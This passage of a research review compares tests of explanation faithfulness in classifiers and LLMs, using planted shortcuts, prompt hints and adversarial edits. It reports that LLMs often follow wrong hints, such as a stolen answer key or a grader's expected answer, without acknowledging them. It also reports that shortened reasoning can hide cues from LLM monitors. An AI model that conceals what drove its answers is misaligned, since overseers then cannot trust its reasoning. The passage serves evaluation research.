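The likely cause is tied scores. Stability is either 0 or 1, and the other two parts are fractions with small denominators, so many explanations get the same total. If that total is the 75th percentile, all of them pass. For Mistral-7B on maths problems, at least 38% of the explanations must have scored exactly at the threshold. With a slightly higher threshold, they would all have failed, and the disagreement rate could have changed considerably.

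The explanations themselves are also a problem. Dhaini and colleagues wanted to use them as worked examples in prompts, so when a model answered incorrectly, they had it write a new explanation for the correct answer. It makes little sense to test whether the new explanation is faithful, because it doesn't explain the model's own answer. They don't say which version they used for the disagreement counts, but the new version was their standard one and the counts cover every item in each dataset, so the counts probably include these new explanations.

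There could be many such cases. When asked for only an answer, without being given examples, the models were wrong on 17% to 32% of the ECQA questions and 61% to 93% of the maths problems. Their error rates may have been different when they also had to explain themselves. The self-consistency check would not detect the mismatch, because it starts from the answer the model gives after reading the explanation. The disagreement rates therefore show that the two tests aren't interchangeable, but they are a poor estimate of how often the tests would disagree about genuine explanations of a model's own answers.

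The choice of test still mattered in practice. Dhaini and colleagues used the highest-scoring explanations as examples in a prompt and compared the accuracy with that from randomly selected explanations. The average change was almost the same for both tests (about one percentage point), but for Mistral-7B on maths problems, accuracy fell by 6 points with examples selected using LExT and by 41 with those selected using the self-consistency check.

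### Measures that rise together

Two tests could disagree about individual explanations but still both detect an improvement. Zhao and Daumé examined this with a measure called PEX, for prediction-explanation consistency. It is the change in the log-odds of the model's label when the explanation is added to the input:

PEX = log(p(label) / p(other label)), with the explanation − log(p(label) / p(other label)), without it

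If a model is 80% sure that a hotel review is genuine, and 70% sure after reading its own explanation, the explanation's PEX score is log(0.7/0.3) − log(0.8/0.2) = −0.54. Zhao and Daumé call an explanation with a negative score inconsistent, and therefore unfaithful. On hotel and product reviews, 62% of explanations from Yi-1.5, 75% from Llama-2 and 86% from Mistral had negative scores. But they trained these classifiers on reviews without explanations, so some scores may be negative because the unfamiliar extra text made the models less confident.

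Training the models to write explanations with higher PEX also improved simulatability, so the two measures agreed on the direction of change. The student model's F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, rose by 1.5 to 9.7 points for all three models on both datasets.

Before this training, the tests disagreed about which explanations were good. Mistral's explanations scored worst on PEX, yet on hotel reviews they raised the student's F1 score by 10.7 points compared with labels alone. Llama-2's explanations scored better on PEX but lowered the student's score by 1.3 points. An explanation can evidently make the classifier less sure of its label and still help an observer predict other labels. In the comparison by Sia and colleagues, simulatability also disagreed with two other tests, since it alone favoured explanations written from the label without the input.

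Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, found that one factor can make two measures rise together while another makes them diverge. They asked ten Llama and Qwen models to edit film reviews and sentence pairs so that the models' own labels would reverse. They recorded how often the labels reversed, how close the edited text stayed to the original, and what share of the edits fell on words that human annotators had marked as evidence.

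Larger models did better on both the first and the third measure, with correlations with model size of 0.87 and 0.78. When the prompt told the models to identify the key evidence before editing, more of the edits fell on human-marked words and the texts stayed closer to the originals, but the labels reversed less often. Overlap with human evidence measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and it correlated with the reversal rate across models at least partly because larger models are better at both. A correlation across models of very different sizes can therefore make two tests look more interchangeable than they are.

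### How much comes from asking different questions?

Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things, as Shanklin and colleagues argue for attributions and rationales. The false explanation of the Spielberg review fails input reconstruction but can pass a test that edits the explanation, because only input reconstruction checks whether the stated reason is enough for the label.

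Differences in what the tests measure are a less convincing explanation for the results from Dhaini and colleagues. One third of the LExT score comes from a procedure nearly identical to the self-consistency check, yet the tests agreed little more than chance would predict. The question-answering part of the score, the tied scores, and the difference between counting any change of answer and counting only the intended one could all have contributed to the low agreement.

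Random variation probably contributed too. When Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the earlier tests three times on ComVE for seven models, the results varied widely because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP varied much less. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that even removing a comma can change an LLM's output, and that evaluations rarely measure this sensitivity separately. Zhao and Daumé measured something close to it by computing PEX with three wordings of the prompt. The Kendall correlations between the scores were roughly 0.27 to 0.56, depending on the model and the pair of wordings. A correlation of 0.27 means that two wordings put only about 64% of pairs of explanations in the same order.

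None of these studies reports how often each test gives the same verdict when rerun on the same explanation, so how much of their disagreement comes from their different questions is unknown. If a third of a test's verdicts changed on a second run, for example, the two runs would agree only two thirds of the time.

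## What do adversarial and synthetic test sets reveal, and what do they hide?

When two tests disagree about an explanation of a classifier's prediction on an ordinary film review, researchers usually don't know the correct explanation. They therefore construct cases where they know at least part of it. They plant a shortcut in a classifier's training data, insert a hint into an LLM's prompt, or alter a text slightly until its label changes. Tests on such data have exposed serious failures in popular explanation methods, but the conclusions can change with the cue used, the model and the scoring method.

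### Planting a shortcut in the training data

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data without being a good reason for it, like the name "Spielberg" in film reviews. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted shortcuts of their own and checked whether explanation methods could find them. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single word that determines the label.
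2. Add texts with the shortcut to a real dataset and label them as the shortcut dictates. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
3. Train one model on the mixed data and another of the same kind on the original data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data really uses the shortcut.
5. Have each explanation method rank the words of the test texts by importance.
6. Score each method by how many of the planted words it puts at the top.

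Two made-up words, "#0" and "#1", appear in three types of shortcut. In the single-word type, the word alone gives the label. In the context type, it gives the label only if another special word is also present. In the ordered type, both words are present and whichever comes first gives the label.

Step 4 justifies using the planted words as an answer key. The labels in the constructed test set depend only on the shortcut, so a model that judged the reviews themselves would be right half the time. The models trained on the original data scored 50%, while those trained on the mixed data scored at least 99.7% on all nine test sets. The mixed-data models' accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average, so they could still do the original task.

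The check is less conclusive for shortcuts of two words. Every text in the constructed test set contains both words, so a model that used only the first word of an ordered pair would also score 100%. Bastings and colleagues discouraged this by adding one of the words on its own to some ordinary training texts without changing their labels. But if a model did rely on one word, an explanation that ranked only that word highly would be correct and still receive only half the marks.

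### Rankings that reverse with the model

Bastings and colleagues tested four families of explanation methods on BERT and on an LSTM, an older kind of network. Three of the families use gradients. The fourth, LIME, removes random sets of words and fits a simple additive model to the results. The table shows what percentage of the top-ranked words were planted words, on short film reviews (SST-2):

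| Method | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: ordered | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 95 | 50 | 51 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| Gradient × Input | 100 | 76 | 92 | 29 | 58 | 31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 100 | 87 | 71 | 71 | 58 | 71 |
| LIME | 100 | 84 | 85 | 98 | 88 | 77 |

For the ordered shortcut, Gradient × Input is best on the LSTM and worst on BERT, and the reverse is true of gradient length. The Spearman correlation between the method rankings on the two models is −0.8. The ranking also depends on the type of shortcut. On the LSTM, Integrated Gradients is best for the context shortcut but third for the ordered one.

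Good results on an easy shortcut did not carry over to harder ones. Gradient × Input found the single planted word every time on the LSTM, but its score for the context shortcut was 76% on short reviews and 35% on long ones.

The method of reducing each word's gradient, a long list of numbers, to one score also made a large difference, though a paper might leave this detail to an appendix. On BERT, treating the list as a vector and taking its length gave 99% for the single-word shortcut on short reviews, while averaging the numbers gave about 42%. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another group, which used averages, found single planted words in only 12% to 13% of cases. All of Bastings and colleagues' results come from one training run per model, so small differences in the table may not be reliable.

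### Changing the labels instead of the text

An earlier method leaves the texts as people wrote them. In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) chose two words at random and gave the training reviews that contained them whichever label was less common among those reviews. They then trained a classifier, checked that it followed the new rule in at least 90% of the relevant cases, and tested whether explanations of its output picked out the two words.

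One study compared LIME and SHAP, another attribution method, with a greedy method that repeatedly removes whichever word changes the output most. The greedy method was the best or among the best on most of the complex classifiers. Those classifiers ignored word order, so removing a word did not leave them with a broken sentence. The method may do worse on a network that reads whole sentences.

When the rule uses ordinary words, the correct explanation is less certain. If "cotton" nearly always appears with "candy", a classifier can follow a rule about "cotton" by looking at "candy", and an explanation that correctly names "candy" will get a lower score. Sippy and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different words and use the scores only to compare methods. Made-up words like "#0" avoid the problem because they never occur in the original data, but they make the text look strange.

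### Steering an LLM with a hint

Planting a shortcut requires training the model. When an LLM is already trained, researchers put the cue in the prompt instead. Anthropic took this method from Turpin and colleagues (2023) and applied it to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

How many influenced cases this yields depends on the hint. In Young's experiment, a program picked one of the three wrong answers to each question at random, and six kinds of hint all pointed to it. Each kind had 5,976 runs (498 questions and 12 models), and the share that yielded an influenced case varied enormously:

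| Hint | Influenced cases | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from a stolen answer key | 3,232 | 54% |
| Answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 47% |
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 34% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 26% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 11% |
| Hinted answer always listed first | 186 | 3% |

The least noticeable cue, the order of the options, produced the fewest cases. Young left it out of the comparison between hints, partly because it adds no text that word matching could detect. Such problems encourage researchers to use obvious cues, which supply plenty of data but may be unlike the influences that matter in practice.

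The wording of a hint can also affect the result. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of influenced cases in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, which Young names as one likely reason for the difference, along with possible changes to the model and a different standard for what counts as an acknowledgement.

Acknowledgement rates are also hard to compare between models because each model's rate covers only the questions on which hints changed its answers. On average, hints changed the answers of Qwen3.5-27B in 44.6% of runs and those of MiniMax-M2.5 in 20.2%, so their rates come from different sets of questions. If models explain themselves differently on questions they find hard, part of the difference between their rates comes from the questions.

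### Small changes that flip the label

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, propose a test that uses adversarial examples. Given a text x, a classifier f and a measure of similarity S, an adversarial example is a text x′ such that

S(x, x′) ≥ θ and f(x) ≠ f(x′)

The two texts are at least as similar as some threshold θ, but the classifier gives them different labels. Adversarial sensitivity is the distance between the explanations of the two labels:

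distance = (1 − τ) / 2

Here τ is a version of Kendall's rank correlation that works for texts with different words. The distance is 0 if the two explanations rank the words identically, 1 if the rankings are reversed, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. Manna and Sett reason that if the labels differ, the classifier's reasoning must differ too, so a faithful explanation should change. They call this condition "necessary but not sufficient" for faithfulness.

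They generated adversarial examples with three attacks:

- replacing important words with words of similar meaning
- misspelling important words
- changing names, places and numbers, which should make no difference to the label

They ran the attacks on BERT and DistilBERT classifiers for film reviews (SST-2), news topics (AG News) and hateful tweets, and kept only examples that the classifier labelled with at least 70% confidence. Word replacement reduced BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 92.4% to 10.8%, and misspelling reduced it to 19.0%. Changing names and numbers rarely worked, so the scores for that attack probably rest on few examples. The results for tweets are also hard to interpret or generalize, because the classifiers had barely learned the task and were only 52% and 54% accurate before any attack.

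### How inconsistent are the two rankings?

Manna and Sett compared their test with three erasure tests: comprehensiveness, sufficiency and leave-one-out correlation. For BERT on film reviews, they combined the results of the three attacks into one ranking of six explanation methods and those of the three erasure tests into another:

| Method | Rank on adversarial sensitivity | Rank on erasure tests | Difference squared |
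|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Gradient | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient × Input | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients × Input | 1 | 3 | 4 |

They conclude that, apart from LIME and SHAP, the methods' results are largely inconsistent with one or more of the erasure tests. The squared differences add up to 12, so Spearman's correlation is

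ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) = 0.66

The two rankings agree moderately. Both put the same three methods in the top half, and the top two methods on adversarial sensitivity are so close (0.76 against 0.74 for word replacement) that their order means little. But with only six methods, two unrelated rankings would agree at least this well about 9% of the time.

The other results are similar. When methods are ranked by their average sensitivity over the three attacks, the correlation with the comprehensiveness ranking is between 0.43 and 0.83 for all six combinations of model and dataset. "Inconsistent" is therefore too strong a description of the rankings as a whole, though it is fair for individual methods, especially Gradient, which comes last on adversarial sensitivity every time but third or fourth on comprehensiveness.

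The three erasure tests agree much more closely with one another. For BERT on film reviews, comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the six methods identically, and their correlation with leave-one-out is 0.94.

We can't tell how much of the gap between 0.94 and 0.66 comes from the tests, because the data changed too. The erasure tests removed words from the original reviews, while adversarial sensitivity compared the original reviews with attacked versions. Running the erasure tests on the attacked reviews as well would have helped to separate the effect of the test from the effect of the data.

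### A doubtful necessary condition

Adversarial sensitivity also has a problem, which we can see with a simple classifier. Suppose the classifier adds up the weights of the ten words in a review, and all the weights are different. A misspelling turns the word with the highest weight into one that ranks only fifth, which lowers the total enough to flip the label from positive to negative. We know the correct attribution before and after the misspelling, because it is the list of weights.

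If the attribution gives each word's contribution to the positive label, only the misspelled word changes place in the ranking. This reverses the order of 4 of the 45 pairs of words, so the distance is 0.09. But if the attribution gives each word's contribution to whichever label the classifier chose, every sign flips along with the label. The ranking is then almost completely reversed, and the distance is 0.91. Random scores would give a distance of about 0.5. The same correct explanation can therefore do much better or much worse than a random one, depending on which label its scores refer to.

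This may account for much of the published results. Manna and Sett define the scores as importance for the predicted label. On film reviews, LIME's distances for BERT were 0.74 to 0.86, so its rankings tended to reverse. We would expect reversals with two labels, because evidence against one is evidence for the other. We would expect fewer with four news topics, and LIME's distances there were lower, at 0.54 to 0.68. Gradient's distances were 0.04 to 0.34. Researchers often compute the Gradient score as a length, which is never negative, so its ranking can't reverse in this way.

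Bastings and colleagues found that gradient length was the best method for BERT on the same film-review dataset. The contrast is notable, although the two studies may have computed the scores differently. To judge which words the classifier relied on, I would give more weight to the planted shortcuts, where the answer is known, than to a test that a correct explanation can fail.

### Adversarial text can be fluent

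Gabriel, Palangi and Choi (2022) showed in *NaturalAdversaries* that adversarial attacks don't have to produce garbled text, despite their reputation for it. The researchers used an attribution method to find the words that most influenced a classifier, then had a small language model write a new text around those words, aiming for the opposite label.

Human raters compared the results with those of two standard attacks, TextFooler and HotFlip. The first figure in each cell is the share of texts that raters found natural, and the second is the share that fooled the classifier:

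| Attack | Hate speech | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 53%, 69% | 57%, 57% |
| HotFlip | 27%, 30% | 64%, 33% |
| NaturalAdversaries, using LIME | 67%, 30% | 73%, 31% |
| NaturalAdversaries, using Integrated Gradients | 73%, 21% | 89%, 27% |

The most natural texts fooled the classifier least often, but more natural text was not always less effective. On hate speech, the LIME version fooled the classifier as often as HotFlip did and produced far more natural text. Manna and Sett based their word replacements on TextFooler but allowed replacements that were less similar in meaning to the original words, so some of their reviews may well read oddly.

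Fluent adversarial texts are not a ready-made substitute in faithfulness tests. The language model writes a new text instead of editing an old one, so there is no near-identical original whose explanation one could compare with the new text's. Using texts built with LIME to compare LIME with other methods would also be unwise.

### The case for constructed data

The main advantage of planting a shortcut in the data is that researchers come close to knowing the correct explanation. They can confirm from the model's outputs that the shortcut decides the label, without inspecting the network's internals.

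A hint provides less information, because we learn that something in the prompt changed the answer but not what else contributed. An adversarial edit provides even less, because we learn only that the label changed.

Constructed data also supply enough informative cases. Young's five written hints changed the answer in 34% of runs, compared with 1.4% for the random words that Siegel and colleagues tried on Qwen2.5-72B. At those rates, collecting 1,000 changed answers would take about 2,900 prompts with hints or 71,000 with random words.

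### Are planted cues too simple?

Real shortcuts are more complicated than a word like "#0", which never appears in ordinary text and always predicts the label. Bastings and colleagues mention classifiers that largely ignore the text of a film review when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10", which is why they tested shortcuts that depend on context and order.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, still consider such earlier studies extreme and built a setup closer to the Spielberg case. They trained GPT-2 on film reviews in which one actor's name appeared only with positive labels and another's only with negative ones. The names were in 0.3% of the training reviews, whereas the constructed texts made up a sixth of Bastings and colleagues' training data. Even so, inserting the "positive" actor into negative reviews reduced accuracy on them from 69.9% to 33.4%.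 When the names were in 1% of the reviews, the classifier misclassified every review with a misleading actor.

A less reliable shortcut had a smaller effect. With rarer names that each matched their usual label only 80% of the time, accuracy on the misleading reviews fell by 4 percentage points. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) tested subtler shortcuts, based on synonyms or a category of words such as cities, which misled LLMs and even models designed to resist shortcuts. The scores that SHAP gave to shortcut words shrank as the shortcut became weaker, so an explanation method that finds a strong shortcut could still miss a weak one.

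At least one result seems to hold for a more realistic cue. LIME did at least as well as Integrated Gradients on every BERT test in the earlier study, and Eshuijs and colleagues found that it also distinguished the planted actor from random names better. But success on a simple cue is generally weak evidence of success on a complicated one, as Gradient × Input's fall from 100% to 35% shows.

### Ignored hints and hidden patterns

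The method would also have nothing to test if newer models ignored hints. Recent Claude models follow wrong hints less often than older ones did, but they still follow some. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) found that hints towards a wrong answer to medical questions changed ChatGPT's answer in 72% of cases, Claude's in 77% and Gemini's in 82%. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of its responses to wrong hints, and the other two almost never did. So the method still works, but if a model follows few hints, the test can only judge its explanations in those few cases, which may not be typical.

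*From Plausible to Actionable* raises the separate concern that synthetic texts may contain hidden patterns that an LLM can exploit. For example, LLMs tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. If a model edits a review to reverse its label and then classifies the edited version, it may respond to something in its own style instead of the intended change. It would then pass the test without giving a faithful explanation. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

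Researchers can guard against some patterns like this. Bastings and colleagues put one of their special words into ordinary training texts, which made it harder for the model to treat the word as a sign that a text was synthetic. Similar precautions are more difficult with an LLM, because outsiders rarely know what it has learned to recognise.

Despite these objections, failure on an easy case still counts against a method. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires a measure to detect a deliberately inserted sentiment word before the other experiments go ahead, because a measure that can't do this can't support any claim about faithfulness. Faithfulness tests should meet the same standard, provided that someone has confirmed that the cue drove the output. By that standard, the result on the ten-word classifier counts against adversarial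 sensitivity, even though no modern classifier is that simple.

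## Why can agreement differ between adversarial and naturalistic data?

We found no study that runs the same two faithfulness tests on adversarial and naturalistic texts, using the same classifier, and compares how often the tests agree. That would be the best way to find out whether the data matter. The evidence comes from separate studies that also differ in model, task and test, and sometimes in text length, which affected the scores in Basu and Chakraborty's experiments. We therefore can't attribute a difference in agreement between two studies to the data alone.

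### The closest comparisons

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tests on different data. Three LLMs decided whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. They explained each decision by scoring the parts of the records and by editing the records in ways that should flip the decision. One test removed the highest-scoring parts and measured how much worse the decisions became. The other checked whether the edits flipped the decision.

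Seven of the ten datasets were established benchmarks of product, beer and restaurant records, and three were synthetic. Explanations did much worse on both tests for one synthetic dataset, which Teofili and colleagues had designed as a worst case. Its records have 105 text fields, compared with three to eight in the other datasets, so the number of fields may matter more than whether the data is synthetic. Also, one test was applied to the scores and the other to the edits, so the results don't measure how often two tests would agree on the same explanation.

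In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) kept the models the same and varied both the data and the tests. They trained three models to write shorter reasoning and compared them with the originals in 15 settings. One test used real records, such as patients' measurements, and checked whether a model's reasoning helped a second model predict the first model's answer for a similar person. The other planted a cue and checked whether an LLM that read only the reasoning could tell that the cue had changed the answer.

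The results differed sharply. On real records, the reasoning became significantly less helpful in 11 of the 15 settings. When the cue was information about the user's opinions, the detection score (maximum 1) never fell by more than 0.08. When the cue was a misleading remark in a medical question, the score usually fell by 0.1 or less, but by more than 0.2 for all three models at the shortest length.

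Most of the loss on real records came from models answering less consistently. For example, Olmo3-7B originally based its diabetes predictions almost entirely on glucose and stated this in its reasoning. In one setting, the trained model still named glucose as the main risk factor but answered "yes" for about half of the patients with borderline levels. Its score on the prediction test fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. An observer can't predict answers that vary at random, however good the explanation is. A planted cue, however, can remain easy to spot in the reasoning. Separating the effect of the data from that of the test would also require running the prediction test on the questions with planted cues.

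In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) varied how natural the cue looked. They asked LLMs for advice and supplied information about the user's views, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails and chat messages, from which the model had to infer those views. An LLM wrote both versions, so even the raw material is synthetic. Two LLM judges with the same instructions decided whether the model's reasoning stated an intention to tailor the answer to the user.

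The table compares how well versions of a test agreed on the ranking of models in three studies. For *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the figure is the average correlation between five observer models, calculated from the published Kendall's W, a measure of overall agreement, of 0.75.

| Study | Data | What varied between versions of the test | Models ranked | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
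| Young | Exam questions with planted hints | Combined method or stricter judge | 12 | 0.67 |
| Gema and colleagues | Requests for advice with LLM-written information about the user | LLM judge | 15 | 0.85 |
| *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Mostly real records | Model acting as observer | 18 | 0.69 |

Agreement doesn't rise or fall steadily as the data become more natural. The estimates are also imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.16 to 0.90 for Young and roughly 0.59 to 0.95 for Gema and colleagues. Whatever the data, two judges with the same instructions should agree more than two methods with different standards, so the table can't show whether agreement depends on the data.

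### When unfaithful explanations are rare

Simple arithmetic shows that agreement can change with the data even if the tests work equally well on both kinds. Suppose two tests each have a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that they flag 90% of unfaithful explanations, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that they pass 90% of faithful ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent. These are the expected results for 100 explanations:

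| Share that are unfaithful | Both flag | Only A flags | Only B flags | Both pass | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41 | 9 | 9 | 41 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 5% | 5 | 9 | 9 | 77 | 82% | 0.25 |

The 5 in the second row is the number of explanations that both tests flag, made up of 81% of the 5 unfaithful explanations (about 4) and 1% of the 95 faithful ones (about 1). Each test flags 14 explanations in total, so chance agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² = 76%. Observed agreement is 82%, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76) = 0.25.

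More generally, if u is the share of explanations that are unfaithful and q the share that each test flags, two equally accurate tests with independent errors have

kappa = (sensitivity + specificity − 1)² × u(1 − u) / (q(1 − q))

The fall in kappa reflects a practical problem. When half of the explanations are unfaithful, test B also flags 41 of the 50 that test A flags. When 5% are unfaithful, test B flags only 5 of test A's 14, because most of those 14 are false alarms and the tests raise different ones. Someone searching ordinary data for a few bad explanations would therefore find the tests much less consistent than someone using a balanced set of constructed examples.

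It is uncertain whether unfaithful explanations are rarer in naturalistic data. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to a wrong prediction. If those were exactly the unfaithful ones, the two imaginary tests would have a kappa of 0.28 to 0.48. But an explanation can be unfaithful without misleading every observer, and a faithful explanation can look misleading if the model answers inconsistently.

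Adversarial data can also be unbalanced. In Zaman and Srivastava's sample of influenced cases, 84% of the explanations did not acknowledge the hint. If we count all of those as unfaithful, the imaginary tests would have a kappa of 0.49, about the same as for naturalistic data in which 16% were unfaithful. The formula gives a low kappa whenever either verdict is much more common than the other.

The way a cue is presented can also shift this balance. In the experiments of Gema and colleagues, all 15 models stated an intention to tailor their answers less often when they had to infer the user's views from raw material. Part of the reason could be that the raw material was harder to interpret, but for the 11 models that also rated the material's clarity, the estimated difference at equal clarity was still 13 to 14 percentage points. Two judges could therefore have a different kappa on summaries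 than on raw messages, even if each judge is equally accurate on both.

The result also depends on the statistic. Gema and colleagues report Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is now the average share of explanations that the two tests flag. For the balanced example, AC1 is 0.64, the same as kappa. For the example with 5% unfaithful explanations, it is (0.82 − 0.24) / (1 − 0.24) = 0.76. So moving from balanced to unbalanced data lowers kappa but raises AC1, even though raw agreement stays the same.

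Gema and colleagues' judges had an AC1 of 0.75, while Young's methods had a kappa of 0.28. Young's counts give an AC1 of 0.58, so well over half of the apparent gap comes from the choice of statistic. Kappa is more useful for finding rare unfaithful explanations, because agreement that ordinary explanations are faithful raises AC1 a lot.

All of this assumes that the tests are equally accurate on both kinds of data, which may be false. A planted hint is usually easier to recognise than a subtle influence in a real record. If sensitivity and specificity both fell to 80%, kappa would drop from 0.64 to 0.36 even with half of the explanations unfaithful. Errors that both tests make on the same inputs, such as broken sentences, would instead raise kappa.

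### When explanations are similarly good

A related problem affects tests that give scores. Suppose that each test's score is an explanation's true faithfulness plus a random error, and that the errors of the two tests are independent and have the same variance. The correlation between the tests is then

correlation = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of errors)

If the errors have a variance of 1 and the true scores a variance of 4, the correlation is 4/5 = 0.8. If the true scores have a variance of only 0.25, the correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The tests are equally precise in both cases, but in the second the explanations differ so little that the errors mostly determine their order. With normally distributed scores, the tests would put about 80% of pairs of explanations in the same order in the first case and 56% in the second, only slightly more than the 50%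 expected by chance.

Constructed data can produce a wide spread of scores. When Bastings and colleagues planted three types of shortcut in short film reviews, the four explanation methods listed earlier scored from 29% to 100% on BERT. On real records, differences can be much smaller. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes an experiment that replaced an LLM's explanation with one from an unrelated LLM that had given the same answer. Even this drastic change lowered the average score for a family of models by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from starting values of around 30% to 36%. Two somewhat noisy tests could easily disagree about explanations that differ by less than that.

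Averaging helps when ranking methods or models instead of individual explanations. If each method's score is an average over 100 texts with independent errors, the error variance falls from 1 to 0.01. The correlation in the narrow case would rise from 0.2 to 0.96 if the methods' true averages still had a variance of 0.25. Averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as a test's bias towards long explanations.

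The rankings in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* also became more stable with averaging. Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.75 for individual observers, 0.86 for pairs and 0.95 for groups of four. Some of that increase is automatic, since any two groups of four drawn from five observers have three members in common. Most of the models that changed places were in the middle of the ranking, where score differences were not statistically significant.

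Methods' scores can also fall within a narrow range on an adversarial dataset. On the LSTM, all four methods from Bastings and colleagues in the earlier table found the single planted word in short reviews at least 95% of the time. Two tests might rank those methods differently simply because their scores were so close. A moderately difficult shortcut would separate the methods better than one that nearly all of them find.

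### Cues that invite a mention

Rarity and narrow spread can both lower agreement on naturalistic data. Planted cues can lower it on adversarial data, because they encourage models to mention the cue without saying that the answer depended on it. For example, a professor's opinion in the middle of an exam question is conspicuous, so a model may well comment on it and then present the answer as the result of its own reasoning. Word matching would pass that explanation, but a strict judge would fail it.

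In this invented example, word matching detects every mention of a cue and the judge detects every admission of dependence, so neither makes any errors:

| Explanations of each kind (out of 100) | Conspicuous cue | Inconspicuous cue |
|---|---|---|
| Admits that the answer depended on the cue | 50 | 50 |
| Mentions the cue but not the dependence | 40 | 5 |
| Doesn't mention the cue | 10 | 45 |
| **Raw agreement** | 60% | 95% |
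| **Kappa** | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The same number of explanations admit dependence in both columns. Kappa differs only because the conspicuous cue produces many more explanations that satisfy one definition of faithfulness but not the other. The pattern resembles Young's results, in which kappa was 0.06 for the professor's opinion hint and 0.42 for the automatic grader hint, although both hints were planted.

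Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that shorter reasoning could add to these ambiguous cases or make the cue disappear from the reasoning. Their medical questions included cues such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain answer. When they trained Qwen3-4B to write very short reasoning, the share of cued answers whose reasoning presented the cue as mere confirmation rose from 11% to 37%. One response read, "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect." This would pass a word-matching test, but probably not a judge looking for dependence on the cue.

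Qwen3-8B's reasoning, by contrast, tended to leave out the remark. The LLM monitor judged that the model had ignored the remark in 40% of responses, up from 6%. Word matching and a strict judge would both fail an explanation that never mentions the remark, so they would agree. The same questions and the same kind of training could therefore reduce agreement between the tests for one model and increase it for another.

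Explanations of naturalistic texts can also mention things that the classifier's label does not depend on. An explanation of a film review's label may summarise the plot before giving a reason, and the LLM judges in the study by Arcuschin and colleagues sometimes mistook a passing reference to an applicant's education for a reason. So neither adversarial nor naturalistic data always gives higher agreement. Agreement depends on how common each verdict is, how much the explanations differ, and how many satisfy one test's definition of faithfulness but not the other's.

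### Predicting answers to similar real records

Some researchers have moved away from planted cues because they doubt that the results apply to ordinary inputs. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) warns that a model, and therefore its explanations, can behave very differently on texts with and without a planted shortcut. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) adds that the faithfulness of an explanation method depends on the model and the task, so a result from partly synthetic data may not hold for the model and dataset of interest.

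*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* instead looks for naturally occurring comparisons. For each person in a dataset, it finds another who differs in at most two recorded characteristics, such as age and cholesterol. An observer model sees the LLM's answer for the first person and predicts its answer for the second, once with the LLM's explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

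normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For Qwen3-32B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 71.2% to 81.4%, a gain of 10.3 of a possible 28.8 percentage points, or 36%. Across 18 LLMs and 7,000 pairs, explanations provided between 11.0% and 36.5% of the possible improvement. The range was wider across datasets, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas about self-driving cars to 42.8% on diabetes records.

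These data are only partly naturalistic. Most of the records describe real people, but the researchers used a template to turn them into prompts such as "This is a male patient, experiencing nonanginal chest pain" and replaced exact numbers with categories like "normal cholesterol". A doctor's notes would be messier and might contain irrelevant details that an explanation could mention. The self-driving dilemmas are invented.

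The paper also applied the method to questions about social stereotypes, using an LLM to edit the questions and create the comparisons. Qwen3-32B scored 9.4% on these and Gemma-3-27B scored 2.9%, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. The synthetic edits or the change of topic could explain the lower scores. The moral dilemmas, which also involve social values, had a similarly low average score without LLM edits.

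More importantly, planted-cue tests usually keep only the inputs on which the answer changed, while the prediction test also includes pairs on which it stayed the same. Much of the benefit of explanations seems to come from these unchanged pairs. The observers wrongly predicted a change for 17% to 39% of them without an explanation, and for 12% to 20% with one.

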